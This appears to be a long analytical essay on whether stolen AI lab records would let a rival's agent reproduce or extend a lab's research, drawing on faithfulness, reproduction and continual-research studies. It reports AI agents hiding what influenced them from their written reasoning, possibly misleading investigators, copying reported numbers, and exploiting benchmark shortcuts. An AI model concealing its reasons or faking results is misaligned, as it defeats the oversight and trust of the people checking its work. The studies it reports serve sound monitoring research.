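Even complete written reasoning may not show why a model did what it did. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires each step to causally affect the conclusion, so a step fails if someone can replace it with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer.

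In early tests, models often failed to mention information they had used. In a common design, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason through reinforcement learning acknowledged the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. Models without that training were even less faithful.

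Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, ran a newer test on 15 open-weight models. Each model received information about a user's leanings, for example in politics, either in the user's message or from a tool, and then a question on which those leanings might sway it. Among the answers that matched the user's leanings, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this happened less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also happened less often when the model had to infer the leanings from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary.

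Research agents get most of their information this way, as raw logs and files that tools return. The reasoning in their transcripts may therefore omit much of what influenced them, although a reader can still examine the tool outputs. This test is limited evidence about research, though, because matching a user's politics is very different from interpreting a training run. The scoring was also done by another AI model. A second AI judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern.

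There is also evidence that written reasoning affects what a model does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small agents decided whether to move files, some of which were locked. With its own reasoning, an agent running on Qwen3-8B never moved a locked file. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for a version of events in which the file was unlocked, the agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. Research mostly requires reasoning, so the reasoning in a research transcript may be more reliable than the hint tests suggest.

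Agents also fail to act on what they write. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples in which an agent correctly reported that a path was blocked and then took it. In the image-classifier project, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and on its next turn proposed another variation on the same design.

This is a bigger problem for people who monitor models than for a thief. Someone who only wants to reuse a result can ignore the agent's explanation and rely on the measured score, or test the explanation with an experiment. The problem is more serious for someone who wants to extend the work, because choosing what to try next depends on knowing why the last thing worked.

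### Who can read them

The investigation that produced those thirty extracts is the best public test of reading an AI company's records from outside. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 reviewing more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading.

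They had good access. OpenAI gave them the raw reasoning, let them talk in some depth with nine of its researchers, and let them use its model GPT-5.6 Sol for free in the analysis, which used about $400,000 of credits. They could ask for more data but could not look directly into the company's systems. They also could not query the model that had produced most of the transcripts, and in effect had GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute.

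The investigators learned a great deal using AI agents, and judged that they could not have done the work in the time without AI. But they could not confirm much of what the agents reported. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues expected that other errors remained, and they could not rule out that an agent had misled them on purpose. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that they did not believe one had, but had no way to confirm this.

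Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions. Shorthand in the records also misled the investigators, who thought one recurring label referred to a stage of a project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Unlike the investigators, a thief could not ask OpenAI's staff what a label meant. But the investigators needed an accurate account of a whole week, and an error anywhere could spoil it. A thief looking for a better training method needs only a few findings that work, and if her agent misreads one, a failed experiment may expose the mistake. The volume of records therefore protects a lab from theft less than the investigators' difficulties might suggest, and it will protect the lab even less as agents get better at reading them.

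### Missing facts and missing skill

Many of the gaps are facts that a lab could have saved with a different setting or one more sentence, such as why the agent discarded a design that gained 2.77 points, what "clean" meant, the reasoning that a summary replaced, and the output beyond the 3,000th character. These gaps are weak evidence about automated research in general, because labs may differ in what they save. A substitute agent can recover some of the missing facts by experiment, though each missing detail lowers its chances of reproducing the recorded result.

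Reasons that a model never states are harder to classify. If a pattern in a log influences an agent but the agent doesn't mention it in its reasoning, the records won't contain that reason. The transcript still includes the log, however, so a skilled reader may notice the same pattern.

Other gaps are in the reader's skill. A reader has to judge which small gains are noise, whether a failed idea deserves another try on a larger model, and when to abandon a line of work. Better records help, but the reader still has to make these judgements. The agent in the image-classifier project had its complete log but still carried stale settings into the next phase and kept varying a design that had stopped improving. So a thief who fails to get such judgement from the records may not be missing anything the producing agent had.

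## Repeating recorded results with a different agent

Re-running is easier to test than the more ambitious grades of use, because the new result can be compared with the recorded one. Public tests use published machine-learning papers in place of a company's internal records. An agent that took no part in the research tries to get the same numbers from the paper alone, or from the paper and its code. In one recent study, some agents also had the files of another agent that had already tried to repeat the experiments. That study is the closest public parallel to a theft of the records alone.

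### With and without the code

Early agents scored low when they had only the paper to work from. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, without the authors' code. It divided the work into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, and averaged 21.0 per cent. It did not outperform the machine-learning PhDs who attempted some of the same papers.

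*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, compares 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors released. For each paper, the researchers set a central result to reproduce, a tolerance and a GPU-time budget before any agent started.

| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent trains the model | 33 | 27% |
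| Data but no code, so the agent writes it from the paper | 33 | 15% |

Each row covers different papers, so some of the difference may come from the papers themselves. For the strongest agent, the difference between the top two rows is too small to rule out chance. But all four agents did worst where they had no code. Code may have helped because the agent could run the authors' own script, which it did in 58 of the 73 successful runs, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs that the researchers classified. A stolen repository would normally contain such scripts.

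Lack of computing power explains few of the failures. On average, a failed attempt used 29 per cent of its GPU budget. The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Stronger agents made this mistake less often.

These scores probably understate what a well-equipped thief could do in late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, but left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a related test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, of whether agents could reproduce biological AI models from published papers. GPT-5.6, a stronger model, scored 85 per cent without its usual guardrails, and GPT-5.5 scored 82 per cent. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the tests differed,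 but 15 per cent is clearly not a ceiling for agents working from papers.

When the code is known to run, the leading agents now re-run it successfully almost every time. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can get the released code from computer science, social science and medicine projects working and answer questions about its output. At launch, the best agent scored 60 per cent on the easiest level. On the hardest level, the agent receives a README file, the code and the data, with no instructions for running them. GPT-5 scored 26.7 per cent on this level in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), using a scaffold made for the benchmark.

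By June 2026 the scores were close to 100 per cent. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, and built a corrected set of 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39, and several other agents solved 38. The rise was only partly due to newer models. GPT-5 scored 84.6 per cent on the corrected set with a different scaffold, more than three times its earlier score on the uncorrected set.

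The near-perfect scores have a narrow meaning, though. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark favours work that already reproduces, because its projects come from Code Ocean, a site for packaged, runnable code. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment with 20 real papers, in which people working with an agent needed less than half the time of people working alone. One in five unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit before the person finished.

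A lab's records will be messier than a Code Ocean package and more complete than a paper.

### How ReproBridge counts a success

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's success depends on the condition of the material it receives. The team, from Google and the University of Waterloo, randomly chose 50 ICML 2026 Spotlight papers that had code and were not purely theoretical. They dropped 14 because files were missing, the experiments needed too much compute, or the work depended on a closed model. They collected 1,463 measurements of the papers' own methods from the main tables of the other 36.

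Five people then repeated the measurements on separate servers. They could use coding agents, but had to inspect the scripts that actually ran and could not repeat a valid run just because they disliked the answer. Their five results gave a range of acceptable values for each measurement:

mean ± the larger of 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 1 per cent of the mean

Here s is the standard deviation of the five results, and the multiplier 2.78 comes from the Student t-distribution for samples of five. The square root accounts for noise in the new run and for uncertainty in an average of only five runs. The margin is therefore about three standard deviations. If the runs are independent and roughly normal, a faithful new run will fall inside the range about 95 per cent of the time.

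For one measurement in HELIX, a paper on filling gaps in time series, the accepted range was 0.125 to 0.134. An agent that had only the released code got 0.153 and failed. A result that beat the published score by too much would also fail, because the aim was to repeat the experiment, not improve on it. Wang and colleagues kept a measurement only if its published score fell inside the range, which left 1,029 measurements.

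An agent can also get the right number without doing the experiment, most simply by copying it from the paper. Wang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inspect the code, logs and output files behind each matching result. It could reject a result if, for example, the agent had copied the value, measured something else or chosen among runs after seeing their scores. A separate session then tried to refute the reasons for each rejection. Two people checked 818 outcomes by hand and found 39 invalid. The auditing model had caught 31 of these and wrongly rejected 4 of the 779 valid ones.

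### Raw code and prepared artifacts

Claude Opus 5 used a paper and its official code to prepare a package containing repaired code, instructions for setting up the software environment, scripts that launch each experiment, and a reproduction guide. The guide explains which settings to use and why, how to turn the outputs into the published statistic, and where the paper and code differ. Opus 5 never saw the five human results.

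Fresh sessions of four models then attempted all 1,029 measurements, once with the raw code and once with the prepared artifact. They had eight H100 GPUs and 24 hours per paper. Wang and colleagues ran the whole comparison three times and averaged the results.

| Model | Success with raw code | Success with prepared artifact | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |
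| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |
| Mean | 76.4% | 92.6% | 16.2 |

The model that did worst with raw code gained the most, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 points to 3.9. Opus 5 could work out most of the missing details itself, while Gemini 3.8 Flash needed them written down. Good records can therefore partly make up for a weaker substitute agent, and vice versa. This matters for premise 4 of the argument that the know-how stays with the agent, because a thief with a mediocre agent loses little if the records are thorough.

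One paper did not explain how to combine four distances into a single score, and its repository had no script for it. Sonnet 5 added them up and reported 60. The guide specified the average, and the next session reported 15. Another paper's release included a new optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts the weights, but not the program used to test it on a language model. Opus 5 wrote the missing program and other supporting material, 6,346 lines in all. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had been unable to run any of the 18 measurements involved, then got all of them right.

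Opus 5 recovered these details from the papers, the code, the repositories' history and its own trial runs, without talking to the authors. In the terms Collins used for the laser builders, most of what the releases lacked was knowledge that somebody could state but hadn't. But Wang and colleagues had already removed measurements that people could not repeat, so they may have excluded experiments that depend on skills nobody can put into words.

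Better material also made the agents' reports more trustworthy. In the first of the three evaluations, the auditor rejected 330 of 3,473 matching results from raw code but only 39 of 3,859 from prepared artifacts. Gemini 3.8 Flash accounted for 173 of the rejections with raw code and 6 of those with artifacts. A thief who relies on a substitute agent would need a similar check, because an agent that only copies a recorded number has not given her a working technique.

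### What an ordinary run leaves behind

Few labs' records will look like a prepared artifact, which an agent built, reviewed and tested for a stranger to use. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to what a thief would get. Opus 5 attempted to reproduce 12 of the papers from their raw code, with no instruction to leave anything for a later reader. Wang and colleagues kept its working directory, including the code, scripts and logs, but deleted the result files and gave the rest to a fresh session of Sonnet 5.

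| What Sonnet 5 received | Success rate | Successes out of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 73.9% | 212 |
| Ordinary files from the Opus 5 run | 81.2% | 233 |
| Prepared artifact | 93.0% | 267 |

Compared with raw code, the ordinary records raised the success rate by 7.3 percentage points, and the prepared artifact, the best material available, raised it by 19.1. The ordinary records therefore produced 21 extra successes, about 38 per cent of the 55 produced by the prepared artifact.

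That percentage is rough because it comes from a single evaluation, and two of the 12 papers supply 115 of the 287 measurements. In the first evaluation of the main experiment, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 219 of the same measurements with raw code and 261 with the artifact, a gap of 42 successes instead of 55. That difference of 13 between evaluations is large compared with the 21 successes that the ordinary files added.

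The comparison also doesn't separate the quality of the records from the quality of the work they describe. Wang and colleagues report that the two Opus 5 efforts used comparable resources, but the preparation had separate roles for planning, building and reviewing, and the ordinary run did not. Some of the artifact's advantage may therefore come from a better reproduction rather than a clearer account of it.

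Removing parts of the artifact gives some support to this reading. Without the guide, Sonnet 5 still succeeded on 89.2 per cent of the measurements, compared with 81.2 per cent when it had the ordinary files. Success fell to 87.8 per cent without the repaired code, 88.5 per cent without the environment setup, and 89.9 per cent without the launch scripts. So no single component accounts for most of the benefit, and working code mattered at least as much as written explanation.

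In a second comparison, intermediate records came somewhat closer to matching a prepared artifact. Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the 45 projects from the hardest level of CORE-Bench. It succeeded on 28 with the raw code, 31 with patched code and a list of fixes produced by a tool called VERITAS, and 33 with a prepared artifact. The patched code and fixes added three successes and the prepared artifact added five, but a difference of one project would change that proportion considerably.

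An automated lab's records probably fall between the ordinary files and the prepared artifact, because a log like the image-classifier agent's already contains much of the information in a reproduction guide. The records come closer to the artifact when the lab's agents keep better notes for their own use.

### When better material made things worse

In the first evaluation, the prepared artifact turned 813 failures into successes and 136 successes into failures. Four papers account for 93 of the 136 new failures, and one of them, on a statistical sampling method, accounts for 50. Of that paper's 19 measurements, Opus 5 succeeded on 18 and Sonnet 5 on 15 with raw code, but neither succeeded on any with the artifact.

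Much of this was bad luck with time and numerical errors. Opus 5 planned 100 rounds at each of three settings but had time for only 55. Some of its numbers matched anyway, but the auditor rejected those affected by the shortened procedure. Elsewhere, one simulation got stuck and produced an undefined value, which spoiled the average for three measurements. Opus 5 declined to repeat only the failed simulation, because that would have meant choosing a run by its outcome. A thief who wanted a working method would not have that concern, so this kind of failure is little evidence of how well she would do.

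Time limits also caused most of the 14 reversals on a paper called LiME. Sonnet 5 had 24 hours for the whole paper. After spending about 83 minutes preparing the data and software, it found that each variant of the model would take between 7 and 92 hours.

Other reversals may come from mistakes in the artifact. More than half of the 136 were results that fell outside the acceptable range, and Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of each one. Preparing an artifact can introduce a wrong setting that every later reader will use. One paper's text gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its released code uses 0.001. Opus 5 had instructions to follow the paper and flag the conflict, so if the authors used the value in the code, the artifact contains the wrong one. A lab's own configuration files are less likely to have this problem, because they record the values used in the runs.

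### The price of a good artifact

Preparing the 36 artifacts with Opus 5 at its highest effort setting cost $5,026 in API fees, or about $140 per paper. This excludes GPU time, which differs widely between experiments, and the cost of checking the results.

An agent with a prepared artifact used fewer tokens, and its API bill was 17 to 24 per cent lower. For openly shared research, savings at that rate would cover the cost of preparation only after all 36 papers had been repeated eight times with Sonnet 4.6, or thirteen times with Sonnet 5.

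A thief may need to get one technique working only once, so she would judge the cost differently. If that technique is anything like the "$100 million secrets" that Amodei described, $140 or even a hundred times that is negligible. So the gap between ordinary records and a prepared artifact offers little protection against someone who has suitable hardware and can buy access to a strong model. She could pay for the same kind of preparation, and would start with more than the raw code that Opus 5 had. GPU time for small experiments is also cheap. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues paid about $12 per run on average, 78 per cent of it for GPU time.

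Premise 4, that the thief cannot cheaply make up for missing know-how, therefore looks weak if the thief wants to re-run results of this size. The published evidence does not cover runs as large as a large company's main training runs.

### From published papers to a lab's internal records

A thief with a lab's records would have information that the agents in the ReproBridge study lacked. No agent received the transcript of the earlier work, and the ordinary files came without their results. From the transcript, the thief could learn which fixes worked and in what order, and she could use the intermediate results to find the step where her own run began to differ. The 38 per cent figure is therefore probably too low for records that include full transcripts.

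Using published papers with official code raises the estimate in some ways and lowers it in others. A paper explains the experiment's purpose and terms to strangers, whereas internal files may have only a short summary full of shorthand. Official code is also meant to run outside the lab that wrote it, while a lab's internal scripts may call software that the thief doesn't have. On the other hand, authors often release less than they used, as with the optimiser that came without its test program, and a lab's repository is more likely to hold the script that produced each number. For experiments that depend heavily on internal software, internal records are probably harder to use overall.

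Wang and colleagues excluded papers if most of the main experiments needed more than 100 GPU-hours each or more than a single machine with eight H100s. An AI company's small trials, such as those in the warm-up project, might fit within these limits, but its large training runs would not. The success rates are therefore higher than a thief could expect when repeating a result at the scale where the lab finally used it.

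Excluding the measurements that human runs failed to confirm also makes the results look better than they would for a random entry in a lab's records. These were 434 of the 1,463 candidates, or 30 per cent. In 183 cases the number did not match the published one, in 186 the experiment would not run because of missing files, incompatible software or faulty code, and in 65 the obstacle was compute or restricted access. If all 434 counted as failures, mean success would fall from 76.4 to about 54 per cent with raw code and from 92.6 to about 65 per cent with prepared artifacts.

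These lower figures are too pessimistic for some internal records. An experiment in a lab's log has normally run at least once on the lab's own systems, so defects that stop it from running at all should be less common than in published code, unless the thief failed to copy something it needs. Disagreements like the 183 are a more likely problem, because some of the small gains in a lab's results tables will be noise. A thief would have to re-run the experiments, possibly several times, to find out which gains are real.

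Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also come from the same developer, so Sonnet 5 may find an Opus 5 session's habits and file layout easier to follow than an unrelated model would. Wang and colleagues did not give the ordinary files to a model from another company, but Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 90.8 per cent with artifacts that Opus 5 had prepared. This suggests that the effect is small when the material is explicit, though it could be larger for rough working files.

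Finally, the researchers chose the measurements and described each one before the agents began. A thief would have to decide which of a lab's thousands of experiments are worth repeating, and a substitute agent that re-runs 90 per cent of experiments correctly may still choose the wrong ones.

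## Continuing the research with a different agent

A substitute agent that extends a lab's work, unlike one that re-runs it, has no recorded number to match. Suppose a thief's agent has repeated the warm-up project's 26 runs and got compatible results. It could next test the shorter warm-up on a larger model, investigate why the gain vanishes at small batches, try to do without a warm-up, or move to another topic in the records. The files show which of these the lab went on to do, if any, but when the recorded work ends, the agent has to choose the next step itself.

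A substitute agent can learn something from the lab's past choices, and it could work for a while through the untried directions listed in the lab's research brief. But each new result changes which remaining ideas are worth trying, and the lab wrote the list before it had those results.

Choosing experiments badly wastes time because most experiments fail even for an agent that knows the project. During one long stretch, the image-classifier agent kept 6 of the 29 changes it tried, or about one in five. An agent that chose half as well would need about ten experiments per success instead of five. If each run takes two and a half hours, the extra five add about half a day, which would matter little to a thief. They add five weeks if each run occupies a large cluster for a week.

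### What an agent gains from its own history

Experimenters can measure how much a record of earlier work helps with the next piece of research. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of related machine-learning problems. In one condition, a single session continued across problems and kept its conversation, code, files and results. In the other, the agent started each problem in a new session with an empty workspace. Both conditions used the same model, data and time limit. The model's weights never changed, so the persistent agent carried forward only text and files, the kind of material someone stealing the records would copy.

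The problems came in nine families of three to five. Three families used synthetic data, one asked for the formula behind a set of noisy measurements, three involved forecasting (electricity use and road traffic, for example), and two used ordinary tables of data from public benchmarks. Problems in the same family were related, but the answer to one would not solve the next. In one synthetic family, for instance, a switch in the data always divided the examples into the same two groups, but the rule within each group changed from one problem to the next. An agent would save time by remembering to look for the switch, but would fail if it reused the old rule.

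Agents had 30 minutes per problem. They could submit any number of solutions but had to choose a final one without seeing the scores on a hidden test. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each was scored on 32 problems, which exclude the first problem in each family because it has no history. Qin and colleagues converted the scores to a common scale with a maximum of 100 and compared the best solution each agent had found by each of four points in time.

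| Share of the 30 minutes used | Average lead of agents with their history (points) | Models for which history was an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.0 | 5 of 5 |
| 50% | 15.7 | 5 of 5 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 2 of 5 |

Agents with a history had a large early lead mostly because they submitted a valid solution sooner, and an agent scored zero until it did. Kimi K3 needed 9.5 minutes with its history and 18.7 without, and Sonnet 4.6 needed 7.7 and 16.3. When Qin and colleagues measured each agent's progress from its own first valid solution, the advantage fell to 1.5 points or less for every model except Sonnet 4.6, which kept a 6.6-point advantage. When they also subtracted the quality of that first solution, no model had any advantage left.

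So history helped agents start but did little for the rest of the work, when they had to decide what to change and when to stop. In one of Kimi K3's persistent runs, for example, the agent reused its earlier search tools and within eight minutes had a formula that predicted the hidden data fairly well. It then added corrections until the formula fitted the visible data almost perfectly. It submitted that version, which predicted the hidden data worse than always guessing the average would have.

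On final results, only Sonnet 4.6 gained much from its history, averaging 70.3 points from a fresh start and about 78 with its history, a gain of 7.6 points. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 gained less than half a point each, and the two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, did slightly worse with their history. Opus 5 averaged 79.9 from a fresh start, so in this test a weaker agent with all its records only roughly caught up with a stronger agent that had none.

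This gives some support to the view that stolen records are worth little, but for a different reason from the one in the original argument. The strong agents did without the records because they could redo the work within half an hour, which does not depend on the know-how staying with anybody. A thief's agent could not redo a large lab's failed training runs so easily, and Qin and colleagues found signs that history matters more when resources are short. When they raised the time limit from 15 to 60 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol on one family, the history improved the final result by less. A group with little compute is like the agent with 15 minutes, so it would gain more from a record of someone else's experiments than a rival with plenty of compute would.

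The final lead of 1.2 points is too small to mean much, since most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. Longer histories may also help in some ways. On the synthetic families, the early advantage was larger on later problems than on the first for four of the five models. But when Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two, four or six earlier problems before the same forecasting task, its first solution improved by 3.6 to 5.5 points and its final one did not improve at all. They ran each version once. Real projects last weeks rather than half an hour, and an agent's records of a long project contain things it could not rediscover quickly.

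### Written lessons and anchoring

A persistent session carries forward code, results, conversation and lessons together, and Qin and colleagues did not measure what each contributes. One of their examples suggests that much of the benefit came from code. Sonnet 4.6 noticed that a forecasting problem had the same structure as the previous one and reused the entire program from that problem, which a different model could also have run. It refitted the program to the new data and dropped a component that no longer helped. Its first solution had an error of 0.532, already better than the 0.596 that a fresh session reached by the end.

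They did test written lessons separately, on the energy-forecasting family. Every problem began with a fresh session, and the only link to earlier work was a set of "insight cards" that the agents had written to summarise past experiments. Each card contained a claim, the evidence for it, a confidence level, the conditions in which it applied, a recommended action and the ways it might fail. Some sessions received cards from earlier problems in the same family, some from unrelated problems, and some received none.

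| Model | Relevant cards compared with none (points) | Relevant cards compared with unrelated cards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.3 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

In the final result, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did much better with relevant cards than with none, but unrelated cards helped them just as much. The cards therefore probably gave them general advice about forecasting or running experiments, which someone who stole the records could also find in a textbook. Relevant cards did change how the agents worked. Three of the four models began with a better first solution than they did with unrelated cards, but overall they took longer to reach good ones, though only slightly longer for GPT-5.4. The results come from four problems per model, so a larger test might show a benefit that this one missed.

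In one good case, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex tool read cards that suggested a pattern repeating every 96 steps, plus a simple correction. It checked the new data and found that the strongest repeat came at about 288 steps, so it kept the idea but changed the period. Its first solution had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 for a session with unrelated cards. By the end, the errors were closer, at 0.413 and 0.477.

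Sonnet 4.6 used its cards less well on another problem. It had 21 cards, some of which appeared to describe the exact dataset it was working on and named the best model so far. It built a model of that type in nine minutes and finished with an error of 0.588. With unrelated cards, it took 21 minutes to produce anything but explored more widely and reached 0.543. With no memory, it reached 0.538. The relevant cards had anchored it to a reasonable first idea that it should have moved on from.

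A true lesson can also do harm. In a persistent session, Opus 5 once began with a large set of experiments and ran out of time before submitting anything. It then wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes. On a later problem it followed the rule, tested only two solutions and scored 0.978 out of 1, while a fresh session tested eight and scored 0.998. Other programs were using the same machine during these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

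A thief's agent could be misled in the same way, and a lab's records contain many more conclusions that could mislead it. The effect could be weaker for a substitute agent than for the agent that produced the records, because a different model may question what the first one took for granted. It could also be stronger, because the substitute cannot tell which conclusions the lab had dropped without recording it. Qin and colleagues had each model read only its own history, so their results do not settle this. The results do suggest that an agent can have a lab's notes without being able to use them well, since even the agent that wrote the notes often failed to benefit from them.

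### When a lab replaces its own agent

AI companies already use agents to continue projects that other agents started. A developer moves its research to a newer model every few months, and the new model takes over the unfinished projects. It has different weights, ran none of the old experiments and, unless the lab trained it on the old transcripts, can learn about them only from files. If continuing a project required the weights of the agent that began it, every change of model would set the lab back as much as losing a whole research team. Since labs keep changing models and keep speeding up, the agent that produced the records cannot be indispensable.

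The argument is sound, but it shows only that no particular set of weights is necessary. Someone who steals the records is in a worse position than the successor model. The successor works for the same staff, who can explain what a label means and which half-finished projects deserve to continue. It has the same internal software and evaluation suites, along with its predecessor's prompts and memory files. If the lab trained it on the old transcripts, its weights also contain some of the old agent's experience. It is usually stronger than the model it replaces, so it can work out things that the files leave out, much as Opus 5 did when it repaired other people's code.

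A rival developer may have an agent as good as the lab's successor agent. The lab's only advantages over that rival are then its staff, its systems and any training on old transcripts. A group that rents a public model is at a larger disadvantage, because the lab may be using a model it has not released.

Public examples of the speed-up are hard to interpret. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents took 11 days in late summer 2026 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. On 9 November the company announced that the same job now took 30 hours. The second run was almost nine times as fast after about two months, but it repeated a finished task with a known end point. A better model, better coordination of many agents, or lessons from the first attempt could each have produced the gain.

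A lab could test the argument by giving a new model the files of an old project, without the staff's help, the internal tools or any training on the old transcripts, and comparing its progress with that of the old agent continuing as usual. The comparison would give a fair estimate of how useful the records are on their own, for that project and that pair of models.

### Improving on published algorithms

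Outsiders who continue from a published paper and its code have none of the authors' staff or systems. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, tried this with eleven papers in fields such as bioinformatics, image segmentation and network security. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received each paper and looked for a measure on which it might do better. It then reproduced the published result and tried to beat it, keeping notes on each attempt. Its instructions limited it to twenty attempts, but in the graph machine-learning case it had not beaten the paper by then and continued to 38. It reported an improvement in all eleven cases, each within a single working day, including a 193-fold speedup of one optimisation algorithm.

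Suwannik did not run the resulting code independently or check whether someone else had already published the same improvements, so the eleven successes are provisional. The choice of papers also made the task easier. Suwannik's students had presented one of them in a seminar, and an AI search tool picked the rest, which had public code and data. In most cases the code ran in under thirty seconds. At that speed an agent loses little time on a bad idea and can make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. The agent also stopped as soon as it beat the paper on one measure, sometimes by very little.

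In the network-security case, the paper's simulator was proprietary, so Claude Code wrote a simplified one, and Suwannik had to compare scores from two different simulators. The agent's success rate was more than double the published one, but the two rates do not measure quite the same thing. Someone who stole scripts that call a lab's internal software would have a similar problem.

In five of the eleven cases, the improvement came from a new algorithm or a replacement for the published one. The paper had supplied a problem, a dataset and a score to beat, and the agent made little use of the published method. Stolen records can be useful in the same way. A results table shows a rival that a certain score is achievable, and a capable agent may then reach it by its own method. In that case, the lab's know-how and most of its files matter less.

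### Mathematics from an unreleased model

The largest body of published results from an agent that outsiders cannot use is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, by a model that was available only inside the company. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical method can give even slightly better approximate answers than current methods do.

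These are finished results, and most of the working records behind them stayed in the company. The release included machine-checkable versions of many proofs, estimates of computing costs and abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and it published only the results it judged significant. The release therefore omits the thousands of problems that led to nothing publishable and anything learned from those failures. Mathematicians had much less to work from than someone with a copy of the company's own files would have.

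A correct proof gives the reasons for its conclusion at every step, whereas a training recipe may contain only the setting that worked. For example, someone who reads that a 500-step warm-up beat a 2,000-step one still does not know why. If outsiders struggle to continue research from finished proofs, they would probably struggle more with finished recipes.

#### Checking and correcting

Checking was quick where a computer could do it, as with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Quanta Magazine reports that formal proofs accompanied about a third of the October results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives 42 per cent of the main results, though the two counts may not cover the same set. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results went out without full verification, according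 to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

OpenAI made the first corrections within a day. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a proof with a sign error and the other two depended on that proof. It also revised fourteen more. The company said its internal audit had found the problems. These early corrections therefore came from the only organisation that had both the working records and the agent, although outsiders had had only a day to read the manuscripts.

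A computer-checked proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. A reader who built on the written argument would be relying on steps that the computer had never checked. Stolen records could contain a similar mismatch, such as a summary that describes a different version of the code from the one that produced the score.

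#### Understanding the proofs

The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the new proofs. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games conjecture for years. She found much of the paper unclear and complained that it cited earlier results without discussing why they applied. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, another mathematician read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

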